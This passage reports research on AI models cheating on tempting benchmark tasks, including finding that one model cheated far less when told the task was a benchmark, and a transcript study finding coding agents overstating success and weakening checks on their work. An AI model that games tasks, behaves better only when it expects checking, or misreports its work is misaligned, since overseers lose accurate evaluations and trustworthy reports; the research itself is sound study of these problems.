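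Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a new benchmark of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, according to a tentative study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

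The added sentence didn't state what the user wanted or forbid anything. If Fable 5.2 had been cheating because it misunderstood the task, the sentence shouldn't have reduced the cheating much. The sentence may have led the model to think more carefully about its conduct, or to behave better because it expected someone to check. If the second explanation is right, tests that a model recognises as tests will underestimate how often it cheats elsewhere.

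Records of real use partly avoid this problem. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce of transcripts of people working with coding agents. It found that two kinds of misconduct were common among the agents, overstating success and weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.
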